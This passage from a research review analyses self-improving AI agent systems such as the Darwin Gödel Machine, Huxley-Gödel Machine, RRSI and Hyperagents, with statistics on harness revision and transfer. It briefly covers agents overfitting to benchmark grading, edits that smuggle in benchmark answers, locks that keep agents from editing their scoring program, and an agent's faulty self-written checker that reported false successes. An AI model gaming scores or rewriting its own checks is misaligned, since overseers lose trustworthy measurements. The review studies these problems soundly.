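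Persistence could partly explain why some models are better improvers than others. Ordinary benchmarks mostly reward a model for finishing a task, so they may reveal little about whether it will keep testing a system that already works. This is a conjecture, because nobody has made the quick models continue for as long as the slow ones. Persistence also can't be the whole explanation, because every model in the evolutionary-search study had the same number of rounds and the results still differed.

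### Why the skill writers looked alike

Noise and the scoring method in the study by Lin and colleagues could have hidden differences of a few points, but probably not differences of 20 or 30. The experiments also differ in how much the agent could improve, what the improver could edit, how freely it could search, and how much each trial cost.

Of these, headroom has been tested most directly. Qian and colleagues had five of their builders write harnesses both for GPT-5.4-mini, which started at 48.8%, and for Gemini-3.5-flash, which started at 76.1%. The gap between the best and worst builders was 29 points with the weaker agent and 14 with the stronger one, but about the same as a share of headroom (57% and 60%). So improvers look more alike when the agent is already good, which was probably the case for two of the three agents in the skill-writing experiment. But the improvers also looked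 alike with Qwen3-235B, which had plenty of room to improve on the software tasks, so headroom explains only part of the flat result. Qwen3-235B often failed to follow the skills it loaded, which may have hidden differences in their quality, but this is untested.

The difference between code and skills probably matters, although the evidence is indirect. An agent can ignore a skill, but code runs every time and can raise the turn limit, repair a faulty tool or answer the question outright. In HarnessOpt-Bench, 17 of 20 runs on OfficeQA changed the turn limit, which no skill could have done. But Kimi-K3 wrote much better skills than weak models did when none of them could see failed attempts, so short texts can also reveal differences between the models that write them. Settling this would require an experiment that none of these studies ran, in which the same improvers get the same records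 of failure and edit only skills in one condition and only code in the other.

Free search seems less likely to be the main reason for the contrast, though it could give strong models an advantage by letting them choose what to test and when to stop. In the evolutionary-search study, every model answered the same fixed prompt in the same loop, and their scores still differed widely. That isn't decisive, because most of those models were writing solutions instead of revising an agent, and the normalized scores can make small differences look large.

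Ursekar and colleagues argue that when trials take few resources, an improver can try many versions and keep the best one, so careful reasoning about each version matters less. When trials take many resources and give noisy results, the improver has to reason well from little evidence, and better models should have a larger advantage. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the evaluation budget. In the study by Qian and colleagues, the builders differed by 31 points even though their trials were short questions with clear answers, so large differences don't require trials that take many resources. The number of practice evaluations in that study had almost no correlation with the final score (0.17), while more reasoning by the same model clearly helped. Meng and colleagues doubled the budget for two models on two benchmarks. Three of the four scores rose, two of them by less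 than three points, and the fourth fell by six.

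## An agent's score and the scores of its descendants

A comparison between models can't easily rule out general ability, because a better model may be better at everything. Comparing versions of one agent that run on the same model avoids this problem, since only their harnesses differ. A system that lets a coding agent rewrite its own code can produce dozens of versions in one run. Each has a benchmark score, and many have "children", the new versions they wrote. If high scorers don't write better children than low scorers, that could be evidence for the predictive claim that task scores do not determine scores at improving.

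### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents and chooses some of them to write modified copies of themselves. The first agent could only run shell commands and view and edit files. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, but every agent in the archive has some chance, and a child can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. The system tests each child on ten tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, it tests a child on another 140 tasks if the child solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two.

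Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, which took about two weeks. The best agent solved 50.0% of the test tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The run itself gives some reason for caution about the alignment assumption, on which this choice of parent relies. In the line of descent that led to the best agent, the score fell below the parent's twice, at rounds 4 and 56. A stricter rule might have abandoned that line. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which describes a system called SICA, the best agent so far always becomes the next editor. (Half the weight in "best" goes to the benchmark score, and the rest to speed and cost.)

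### The value of an ancestor

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which first appeared in October 2025, argue that an agent's score is a poor guide to its value as an ancestor. They call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch. To measure an ancestor's value they define clade metaproductivity, or CMP. A clade, in biology, is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and CMP is the expected score of the best agent in the clade when the search ends:

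$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(T,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'\in C(T_B,a)}U(a')\right]$$

Here $T$ is the current family tree, $\pi$ is the search procedure, $T_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, $C(T_B,a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ in that tree, and $U(a')$ is the true success rate of agent $a'$. This form assumes that the search can identify the best agent at the end.

CMP measures a level of performance, whereas the improving score $Q$ measures a gain. Since the clade includes $a$ itself, an agent that scores well but writes useless edits can still have a high CMP. CMP also depends on $\pi$, because an agent that gets more children has more chances of a good one.

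Nobody can observe CMP during the search, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by pooling the test results of the whole clade so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks passed by agents in the clade of }a}{\text{tasks attempted by agents in the clade of }a}$$

In this invented family tree, agents A and B have two children each, and every agent has attempted 50 tasks.

| Agent | Parent | Tasks passed | Score |
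|---|---|---|---|
| A | first agent | 25 | 50% |
| A1 | A | 23 | 46% |
| A2 | A | 24 | 48% |
| B | first agent | 21 | 42% |
| B1 | B | 26 | 52% |
| B2 | B | 29 | 58% |

Agent A scores 8 points higher than agent B, but B's children score higher than A's. The pooled estimate is 48.0% (72/150) for A and 50.7% (76/150) for B, so pooling reverses their order.

To choose the next parent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its clade's success rate, and the agent with the highest number writes a child. The distribution is wide when a clade has few results, which gives new agents a chance of being chosen, and it narrows towards the end of the search. B2 is also in this draw, and at 58% it would be the most likely parent here, as it would be in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system separately chooses which agent to test next, one task at a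 time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

Wang and colleagues also prove that access to the true CMP is enough to implement Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which *Goedel Machines* describes as making self-rewrites that are optimal within the limits of what it can prove. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, and that each self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget while proofs use none. It also assumes that at each step the machine chooses only between keeping a parent and keeping its child. An agent's CMP is then the expected final result of keeping that agent, so choosing the one with the higher CMP is optimal. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a pooled success rate comes close to the true CMP.

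### The correlations and the results

Wang and colleagues compared their system with SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine. All three started from the same agent, which scored 40.0% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 20.3% on Polyglot, and each had 800 task attempts for testing. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen model wrote the edits and a small one solved the tasks.

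After each run, they correlated the score of each agent's best descendant, not counting the agent itself, with the figure they treated as the method's guide for choosing parents. For SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, this was the agent's own score. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, it was the clade estimate, excluding the agent's own results and the branch that contained the best descendant. In the invented tree, B's best descendant scores 58%, and the estimate would be 52%, from B1 alone.

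In the table, the correlations weight each agent by the number of tests behind its prediction, with the unweighted figures in brackets.

| | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, SWE-bench | 0.44 (0.44) | 0.29 (0.41) | 0.78 (0.51) |
| Correlation, Polyglot | 0.27 (0.27) | 0.38 (0.36) | 0.63 (0.87) |
| Final score, SWE-bench | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
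| Final score, Polyglot | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| CPU-hours, SWE-bench | did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
| CPU-hours, Polyglot | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

The final SWE-bench scores are 30, 32 and 34 tasks out of 60, and Wang and colleagues give one result per method, so chance could easily explain the order. The Polyglot scores all match whole numbers of tasks out of 59, which would put the top two methods two tasks apart there too. The savings in time are much larger, but they don't show that the Huxley-Gödel Machine chose better parents, because every method was allowed 800 attempts and the Huxley-Gödel Machine also ran edits and tests in parallel.

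In a larger run with 8,000 attempts on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its starting agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The score also rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, so at least some of the improvement was general. The other two methods had no run of this size.

Wang and colleagues don't report how many agents entered each correlation, but their settings give a rough idea. SICA tests every agent on the full set of tasks, and on SWE-bench it broke down after 360 attempts, enough to test six agents. A correlation of 0.44 among six agents is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for adding agents would produce about 55 in 800 attempts, with an average of 15 tests each. The agents in a tree also aren't independent, because all the ancestors of the best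 agent share it as their best descendant, so one exceptional or lucky agent sets the value for its whole line.

The correlations also come from different trees. This analysis uses the same predictor for SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, so their figures can differ only because their trees differ. A fairer test would compare the clade estimate with the agents' own scores within one tree.

### Why B's children might be better

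B may have better children because it is better at editing. If so, and if B really is worse at the tasks, the mismatch supports the predictive claim. But other causes could produce the same family tree.

One possible explanation is luck. With 50 tasks and a success rate near one half, a measured score has a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 10. A's 8-point lead over B could be chance, and so could the lead of B's children over A's. Noise also weakens correlations. If half of the variance in both the parents' scores and their best descendants' scores were noise, a perfect correlation between the true values would be measured as about 0.5. The low correlations for SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine are therefore compatible with a strong relation between the true values.

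In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, agents with few tests can also score high by luck. Easy tasks finish sooner, so they are more common among an agent's first results. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks, after which their scores fell quickly. The bias was barely visible after 50 tasks. The descendant with the best score in a clade may therefore just be one that the system hardly tested.

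The measure uses the best descendant's score, so producing more descendants can raise it by chance. If all the children had the same true score and 50 tests each, the best of ten would score about 7 points higher than the best of two. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives more children to clades with good results, which may have raised its correlation between the clade estimate and the best descendant's score.

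Children also inherit their parent's code. Suppose B had just gained a powerful editing tool with a small bug that made it fail several tasks. Any competent editor could fix the bug, and the child would outscore both B and A. B would then be a valuable ancestor without being a better editor than A. Inheritance can also explain why scores in one branch of a clade predict scores in another, since both branches start from the same code. It raises the correlation between an agent's own score and its descendants' scores, whereas noise lowers it. A good agent passes on good code even if it edits badly, so a positive correlation doesn't show that high-scoring agents are good editors.

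Wang and colleagues also used one model to solve the tasks and another to write the edits, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs on Polyglot. A harness could suit one model better than the other, even if task scores and editing ability were correlated within each model.

### Changing the search

Later systems changed the search and got better descendants, sometimes without trying to choose better parents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the clade-based choice of parent but gave the editor more evidence. The paper describes each edit in earlier systems as a response to one failed attempt. Its own editor may instead see two of the agent's attempts at different tasks, or another lineage's attempt at the same task.

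Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. Suppose a failed task depends on four parts of the harness, one of them faulty. An editor that picks one of the four at random has a one in four chance of finding the fault. If a second failure has the same cause but depends on only two of those parts, the chance rises to one in two. The editor is no more skilled, but its children will be better on average. With this method, they raised the score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%.

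Help with judging edits has a similar effect. *Predict Before You Modify* reports that adding predictive guidance to the Hyperagents system raised the average score of all descendants on ten coding tasks from 17.0% to 29.5%. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience across lineages. The best agent reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine after the same number of new agents. When an agent draws on what other lineages have learned, its children's scores are a weaker measure of its own ability to edit.

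Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, chose parents without clade statistics. They object that the Huxley-Gödel Machine tests agents on random tasks, so an agent that happens to get easy ones scores well. Their system tests agents on a fixed set of 50 tasks, and a language model compares the agents' code in pairs without seeing any task results. The system chooses each parent by combining an agent's rank in these comparisons, its rank by score, and a penalty for having been a parent often. A comparison costs about four cents, and running all 50 tasks costs about six dollars.

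Using the same Qwen models as Wang and colleagues, this system reached 31.1% on Polyglot in 224 CPU-hours, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5% in 347. The scores are too close to rank the two methods, but a search can evidently do about as well without using descendants' results. Fu and colleagues' four runs with o3-mini solving the tasks scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, so repeated runs of one method can differ by more than the two-task gaps between the earlier systems.

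Researchers could isolate editing ability with a crossed design, in which agents from a finished tree each revise the same set of other agents using the same model. Wang and colleagues didn't run this test, but Zhang and colleagues made a related comparison. They repeated the Darwin Gödel Machine's search with the first agent as the editor throughout. Scores rose in the early rounds, but progress soon slowed, and the full system scored higher on both benchmarks. The evolved agents therefore seem to have been better than the first agent at editing as well as at the tasks. This supports the alignment assumption when scores differ widely, but we can't infer from it which of two agents a few points apart would be the better editor.

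## Choosing which changes to keep

An improver can write good edits and still make an agent worse by keeping the wrong ones. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors, a program written by people decides which versions to keep, so their results don't show how well a model would choose. Lehmann and Vahdati count selection as the last of four parts of improving. They used no such program and measured every version the models produced.

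The experiment covered seven models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Sol and Opus also ran at a higher reasoning effort, for a total of nine conditions. In each condition, the model built three harnesses from scratch and revised each one twice. This produced 27 lineages with three saved versions each, or 81 snapshots. Every snapshot played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 once.

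For each level it completes, an agent scores $100(b/a)^2$, where $b$ is a human baseline for the number of actions and $a$ is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25. Later levels count for more, and a level that takes over five times the baseline scores nothing.

Before each revision, the model received the harness's source code along with the scores, costs and records of play from the five development games, but nothing from the twenty held-out games. It could change any file it had written or leave the harness unchanged. A new version had to run and interact with two of the games, but it didn't have to reach a minimum score. The model couldn't play the games itself while editing, so it had to decide whether to replace the old version before the new one had a score.

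### The adaptation gap

Let $J_{\text{dev}}(H)$ be the average score of harness $H$ on the development games and $J_{\text{test}}(H)$ its average on the held-out games. If $H_0$ is the initial harness and $H_t$ the harness after $t$ revisions, the adaptation gap is

$$G_t=\big[J_{\text{dev}}(H_t)-J_{\text{dev}}(H_0)\big]-\big[J_{\text{test}}(H_t)-J_{\text{test}}(H_0)\big]$$

A positive gap means the agent improved more on the games the model had studied than on new ones. After two revisions, the average gain was 8.42 points on the development games and 2.80 on the held-out games, so the gap was 5.62. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have had no average benefit on new games or a useful one.

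The interval is wide because the lineages differed so much. Fifteen improved on the held-out games and twelve got worse, and the changes had a standard deviation of 11.9 points. Lehmann and Vahdati needed more lineages, because rerunning each harness many times would not have helped much. If all the harnesses were as noisy as the one they ran ten times, unlimited reruns would have lowered the smallest average gain that the study could reliably detect only from about 6.5 points to 5.9.

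Noise matters more when judging a single lineage. The harness they ran ten times had originally scored 53.6, up from 20.4 earlier in its lineage. Its ten scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4 and averaged 48.5, so most of the gain was real, but about five points of it were probably luck.

The interval for the gap, 1.78 to 9.77, covers only variation between lineages on the same 25 games. The games also differed a lot, with an average change over all lineages of −15.0 on one held-out game and +20.4 on another. A rough calculation from the published changes for each game suggests that, if revisions helped studied and new games equally, five randomly chosen games would still show an average gain at least 5.6 points higher than the other twenty about 7% of the time. Much of the gap comes from one development game, on which the average gain was 18.8 points. Without that game, the gap falls to 3.02.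 The models probably fit their revisions partly to the games they had studied, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Fifty-four revisions and no refusals

None of the 54 revisions left the parent harness unchanged. The smallest revision changed 84 lines of code, and the median revision changed 449. Astra rewrote a harness that already scored 97.1 on the held-out games.

Lehmann and Vahdati calculated what would have happened if someone had compared each lineage's three snapshots afterwards and used the one with the highest development score.

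| Version used | Held-out score | Gain over initial | Lineages better / worse / unchanged | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 24.54 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 27 | $10.30 |
| Second revision | 27.34 | 2.80 | 15 / 12 / 0 | $7.57 |
| Highest development score | 29.06 | 4.53 | 13 / 5 / 9 | $9.15 |
| Highest held-out score | 30.66 | 6.13 | 18 / 0 / 9 | $9.80 |

This rule gains 4.53 points over the initial harness (interval 0.81 to 8.68), and fewer lineages get worse. It returns to the initial harness in nine lineages. In one of them, Sol's revisions cut the cost from $31 to $7 a game, but the held-out score fell from 44.0 to 22.0. The development score also fell, from 37.1 to 31.7, so there was evidence for keeping the original once the new version had been played.

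The last row of the table isn't a usable rule because it uses the same scores for choosing and reporting. It also overstates what perfect selection could achieve, since the best of three noisy scores is partly due to luck.

The rule needs a test on new lineages because it first appears in Lehmann and Vahdati's records on 3 September 2026, after they had tabulated most of the held-out scores on 31 August. To check how much the rule depends on particular games, they left out one development game at a time, and the gain over the initial harness stayed between 3.95 and 4.16 points. The rule's advantage over always using the second revision is 1.72 points, but the interval for that advantage included zero in four of the five checks. When the rule used only one development game, the gain over the initial harness averaged 2.64 points, and the advantage over the second revision disappeared.

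All seven models treated every set of records as a reason to rewrite the harness, often extensively, so the study gives no sign that stronger models are better at leaving a good harness alone. These results don't establish that the models are bad at comparing versions, because the models never had both scores when they chose.

Two revisions are also too few to predict the result of a longer process. The gap was 4.13 points after the first revision and 5.62 after the second, but the increase could easily be due to chance. A third revision of all 27 lineages would have cost about $5,200.

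### Longer runs and lucky draws

Agents can lose earlier gains as a run continues. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) followed agents through repeated harness updates on command-line tasks and hard academic questions, saving snapshots along the way. They found that frequent updates may not raise held-out scores, and that a useful intermediate version may collapse later. According to Lehmann and Vahdati, one schedule in that study completed 39 of its 40 updates while test success fell by 14.5 percentage points, so the number of completed updates was a misleading measure of progress.

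More rounds don't necessarily produce better proposals. *When Rules Learn* (2026) describes an agent that searches for relevant legal cases and writes its own search rules. Whether the agent used the strongest or the weakest model studied, its new rules did not steadily improve from phase to phase. Each phase produced both effective and ineffective rules, so the system's success depended largely on which rules it kept and combined.

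Selecting versions by their scores may still produce little. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports that, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, harness revision did no better than simple ways of using the same budget for extra attempts, whether or not the methods had test cases to check their answers. The revised harnesses also generalized poorly to new tasks. Under matched budgets on ARC-AGI-3, however, revision beat the search baseline by 80%, and on EdgeBench, another set of games, by 11%. Those gains came from adapting a harness to each specific task. A change that helps with only one game is useful in that setting but would fail in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, where the harness had to work on twenty other games.

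An agent that succeeds only because it tried again can also appear to have learned. *SEAR* credits Lin and colleagues with showing that much apparent self-evolution is this kind of "lucky resampling", but the main results of their study don't establish this. *SEAR*'s own robot experiments give more direct evidence by comparing agents that inherit a library of code and notes from earlier tasks with agents that start each task with nothing.

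In 276 pairings of a model and a task, two runs without a library both failed completely. A run with a library achieved some success in 32.5% of these pairings, while a third run without one did so in 22.5%. So over two thirds of the successes with a library would probably have happened without it, and the library seemed to add about 10 percentage points.

### Rules for proposing and accepting changes

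Better rules can prevent some of these failures. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, ran searches of 20 to 40 rounds and improved results on benchmarks that were not used in the search. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 performed the tasks, proposed edits to the harness and screened the proposals, but the researchers set the rules for this process.

One set of rules limits what the model can propose. In round $t$ of $T$, a candidate may contain at most

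$$b_t=b_{\min}+(b_{\max}-b_{\min})\cdot\tfrac12\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

edits, rounded to a whole number. The limit starts at three or four and falls to one, so it gradually becomes clearer which edit caused a change in score. The model also sees a record of every edit already measured, including the idea behind it, its effects on score and cost, and whether its candidate was accepted. If the score hasn't risen by more than the noise for three rounds, the system reserves one candidate for a part of the harness that no edit has touched. It also marks parts for deletion if recent edits to them have produced no gain.

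A second set of rules determines which candidates are kept. First, Opus reads the changed code before scoring and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. This way, a candidate that contains answers never gets an inflated score.

The next rule accounts for noise. Before the search, Xia and colleagues scored the unchanged harness several times and used the spread as a noise tolerance $\delta$. On Terminal-Bench, $\delta$ was three passes out of 178 attempts. If $\hat S(H')$ is the candidate's measured score and $S^*$ the best score so far, the candidate must satisfy

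$$\hat S(H')\ge S^*-\delta$$

Without this floor, a search could accept one small loss after another, each of which looked like noise.

Finally, a higher score has to justify any extra cost. Let $\Delta S$ be the rise in score over the current harness and $\Delta C$ the relative rise in tokens, the units of text that the model processes. If $\Delta S$ is greater than $\delta$, the rule requires

$$\Delta C\le\beta_0+\beta_1\Delta S$$

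On Terminal-Bench, the rule allows 10% more tokens, plus another 25% for each extra pass. One candidate gained seven passes, so it could use up to 185% more tokens. It used 130% more, and the rule accepted it. Another candidate added a similar final check but gained only three passes, which was within the noise, and used 26% more tokens, so the rule rejected it. In the coding runs, a candidate whose gain is within the noise can be accepted only if it saves tokens or adds a kind of component that no accepted edit has included.

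The rules reduce the influence of luck but don't remove it. $S^*$ is the highest of many noisy scores, so it is probably too high, and the system still picks the highest-scoring candidate that passes.

### What the rules added

Xia and colleagues tested the rules by switching them off in a search on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal assignments, while keeping the model and the number of candidates the same. The table gives scores on the practice tasks, on new Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work.

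| Search | Practice tasks | New tasks, same benchmark | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No rules | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Proposal rules only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Acceptance rules only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Both | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The search without rules gained most on the practice tasks, at 3.4 points, but only 0.6 on the other benchmarks. The search with both sets of rules gained 1.1 points on the practice tasks and 3.9 on the other benchmarks. Both searches gained about two points on new tasks from Harvey LAB, so those tasks alone would not have revealed the difference. The search without rules seems to have learned patterns specific to one benchmark rather than the answers to its tasks, and a held-out set from the same benchmark can't detect that kind of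 overfitting.

Xia and colleagues also ran an earlier method, Meta-Harness, from the same starting point. Its final harness included 730 words of mandatory instructions on how to work, which closely followed how Harvey LAB grades answers. The harness named no tasks and scored well on new legal assignments, but it gained only 0.9 points on the other benchmarks. The search with both sets of rules accepted four of 32 candidate edits. All four improved a final check in which the agent rereads its own work, for example to find a figure it should have copied from a source document.

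The result also held in a second search from the same start, which scored 43.7 on the other benchmarks. Xia and colleagues report repeat searches only for the full set of rules, so the ranking of the partial versions is less certain. In the other two domains, the full method raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 82.0% to 83.8% after a search on Terminal-Bench, and the score on an engineering benchmark from 17.7% to 22.0%.

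Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the final harness used 55% more tokens than the original on the legal assignments. That can't be the whole explanation, because the search without rules produced a harness that used even more tokens and gained less.

These gains are compatible with Lehmann and Vahdati's findings. After a first screen, Xia and colleagues' system scored each remaining candidate on dozens of tasks, at least twice per task, before deciding what to keep. In the legal search, it rejected 28 of the 32 candidates. The models that wrote ARC-AGI-3 harnesses had to decide without a score, and they never kept the old version.

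### Whether a selection rule counts as the model's ability

The rules added 3.3 points on the other benchmarks, and this difference can't come from the model's weights because the same Opus 4.8 proposed the edits with and without the rules. The points count towards the improver's quality $Q$ if the improver is the whole system, including the rules, but not if the question is how good Opus itself is at improving agents.

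A shared rule is still a fair way to compare how well models propose changes, but it hides differences in how well they judge those changes. A model that would have discarded a bad edit gets no credit for that, because the rule discards the edit for every model. HarnessOpt-Bench comes closer to measuring the model's own ability, because the improver decides which versions to test and which one to submit.

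Selection isn't cleanly divided between the model and the rules. Opus does part of it when it checks edits for details specific to the benchmark, although people told it what to look for. Most of the remaining rules are a few lines of code that any of these models could probably write if asked. But a model may not be inclined to test its changes unless asked, which could be why GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes made the agent worse in RSI-Env.

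Setting the thresholds also took judgement. Xia and colleagues chose cost allowances that would let through the largest real improvement from the opening rounds and exclude a marginal one, so someone had to decide which improvements were real.

A model that writes its own test can write a bad one. In one of *SEAR*'s experiments, agents practised robot tasks without an outside judge. One run of Claude Opus 5 built a program to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the program on sixteen attempts, three of which were failures, and by chance the object hadn't moved in any of the three. The program reported success on 699 later attempts, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Since a reported success ended the attempt, the robot usually didn't try again. The agent also saved the verdict in its notes as a fact, and every later session inherited it. The run scored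 4.6% overall, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

Researchers could measure selection separately by giving each model the three snapshots from a lineage, with their development scores and costs, and asking which one to use. Lehmann and Vahdati have already scored all 81 snapshots on the held-out games, so this test would not require playing any more games. A model that did better than always picking the snapshot with the highest development score would show some judgement of its own, provided it had not seen the published results.

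## Moving an evolved improver to a new domain

The searches by Xia and colleagues followed fixed, human-written rules. In the Hyperagents system, by contrast, a program can rewrite the code that proposes its changes, so its improver can get better during a run. After the runs, Zhang and colleagues, who published this work in March 2026 and revised it in November, moved the evolved improvers to a kind of task they had never worked on. An improver that still helps there must have learned more than facts about its old tasks.

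### One editable program

A hyperagent is a Python program with two parts, a task agent and an improver. The task agent puts a task into a prompt, calls a language model once and reads the answer from the reply. The improver is a language model with a shell and a file editor. In the starting version, its entire prompt is one sentence, an instruction to "modify any part of the codebase". The codebase includes both parts, so the improver can rewrite the task agent, its own prompt and its own control code.

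The system keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and its way of choosing parents, but drops the fixed step that specified what an agent should change. Instead, the parent's improver chooses what to change and writes a new version of the whole program.

Hyperagents can't edit the scoring program, the tasks, the language models, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the scores, and to keep runs comparable. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a later system that also improves the evaluator. A new evaluator can replace the old one at set checkpoints if it does better on examples with trusted answers.

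### The two original tasks

The improvers evolved on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, code that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns to move. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

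Zhang and colleagues did five runs of 100 rounds each. The median test score of the best agents rose from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review and from 0.060 to 0.372 on robot rewards. With the improver frozen in its original form, the scores after 100 rounds were 0.0 on paper review and 0.213 on robot rewards. So the hyperagents needed to change their improvers to make much progress, at least from this starting point.

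The agents needed less help from the search when people wrote a better procedure. The researchers rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed step so that it asked a model to study the task, the score report and the agent's logs, and then propose one general improvement. This version scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards. The hyperagents scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

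In a side experiment, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which began as random choice. In all five runs they soon replaced it with a version of a standard search formula that gives a bonus to agents with few children. The average test score over the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the human-written rule. None of these differences was significant.

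### Scoring an improver with imp@k

Zhang and colleagues compare improvers by imp@k, short for improvement@k. An improver $M$ starts with a task agent $A$ and produces up to $k$ new agents from $A$ and its descendants. Let $A^*$ be the new agent with the highest score on the validation tasks, which serve only for choosing between agents. Then

$$\text{imp@}k(M,A)=S_{\text{test}}(A^*)-S_{\text{test}}(A)$$

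where $S_{\text{test}}$ is the score on separate test tasks. The system may write changes to the improver into the new agents, but it never runs those changes, because $M$ makes every edit.

Unlike $Q$, imp@k measures the result of a whole search, so it depends on the archive and the parent rule as well as on $M$. Zhang and colleagues also count rounds rather than computation. An evolved improver may make more model calls per round than the original, up to a time limit, so equal values of $k$ don't guarantee equal computation.

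### Transfer to grading mathematics

The new task was grading answers to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) published 1,000 proposed solutions graded by human experts, and sorted the grades into four labels: correct, almost, partial and incorrect. The agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and must give the right label. Zhang and colleagues used 100 of these tasks for practice, 100 for validation and 100 for the test.

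One hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs got 50 rounds with its improver frozen. All five scored 0.0 on the test before these rounds, and their median imp@50 was 0.630 (95% interval 0.540 to 0.630). The original hyperagent also started at 0.0, and its median imp@50 was 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130). Agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine also had a median of 0.0.

The difference between the two kinds of hyperagent is very unlikely to be luck. With five pairs of runs, an exact two-sided version of the test that Zhang and colleagues used can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so their p < 0.05 must come from a one-sided test or an approximation. But all five transferred hyperagents gained at least 0.54, while the original never gained more than 0.13. If the two were equally good, a complete separation in either direction would happen by chance about once in 126 experiments.

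The result for the Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to interpret. After the move, its agents seem to have run with the original fixed step, which is designed to improve coding ability, instead of the customized one. The result fits Liu and van der Schaar's warning about fixed procedures in new domains. But it doesn't show how well the agents would have done with the customized step, which was written in fairly general terms and could probably have worked for grading too.

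### Which half did the work

To find out which part of the hyperagents was responsible, Zhang and colleagues made two versions of each transferred hyperagent by removing either every code change to the improver or every code change to the task agent. This left one version with an evolved task agent and the original improver, and the other with an evolved improver and the original task agent. They ran each version for 50 rounds.

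| Transferred part | imp@50 in the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The evolved improver worked as well with the original task agent as with its own. The medians differ by one task in 100, and the means, calculated from the individual runs, are both 0.606.

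The effect of the task agent is less certain. Its median was only 0.100, but the 95% interval runs from 0.0 to 0.560 because the original improver reached 0.56 in one run with a transferred task agent. Some evolved task agents contained general code for handling malformed replies, which might have helped in that run. A transferred task agent can sometimes help, then, but it added nothing on average once the evolved improver was present.

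According to the published description, the researchers removed changes based on whether they affected the improver or the task agent, so changes to shared tools may have stayed in both conditions. If so, the tools can't have been enough without an improver that used them, but the improver's gains could still have depended on them. A further condition that removed the tools would settle this.

### What the improver had acquired

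The improvers accumulated code for keeping and reading records. One addition scanned recent result files, calculated the success rate and collected error messages. It then put this summary in the improver's prompt, along with an instruction to look for weaknesses. Another, the performance tracker, stored each version's score and compared the average of the latest five with the average of the previous five.

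They also wrote notes to themselves. In one run, the memory file recorded that version 55 had predicted conference decisions with 63% accuracy but accepted too few papers, while version 64 had 61% accuracy and a better balance. Version 66 had fallen to 52% after accepting 94% of papers. The improver attributed this to an earlier edit that had overcorrected, and planned to restore clear criteria for rejection.

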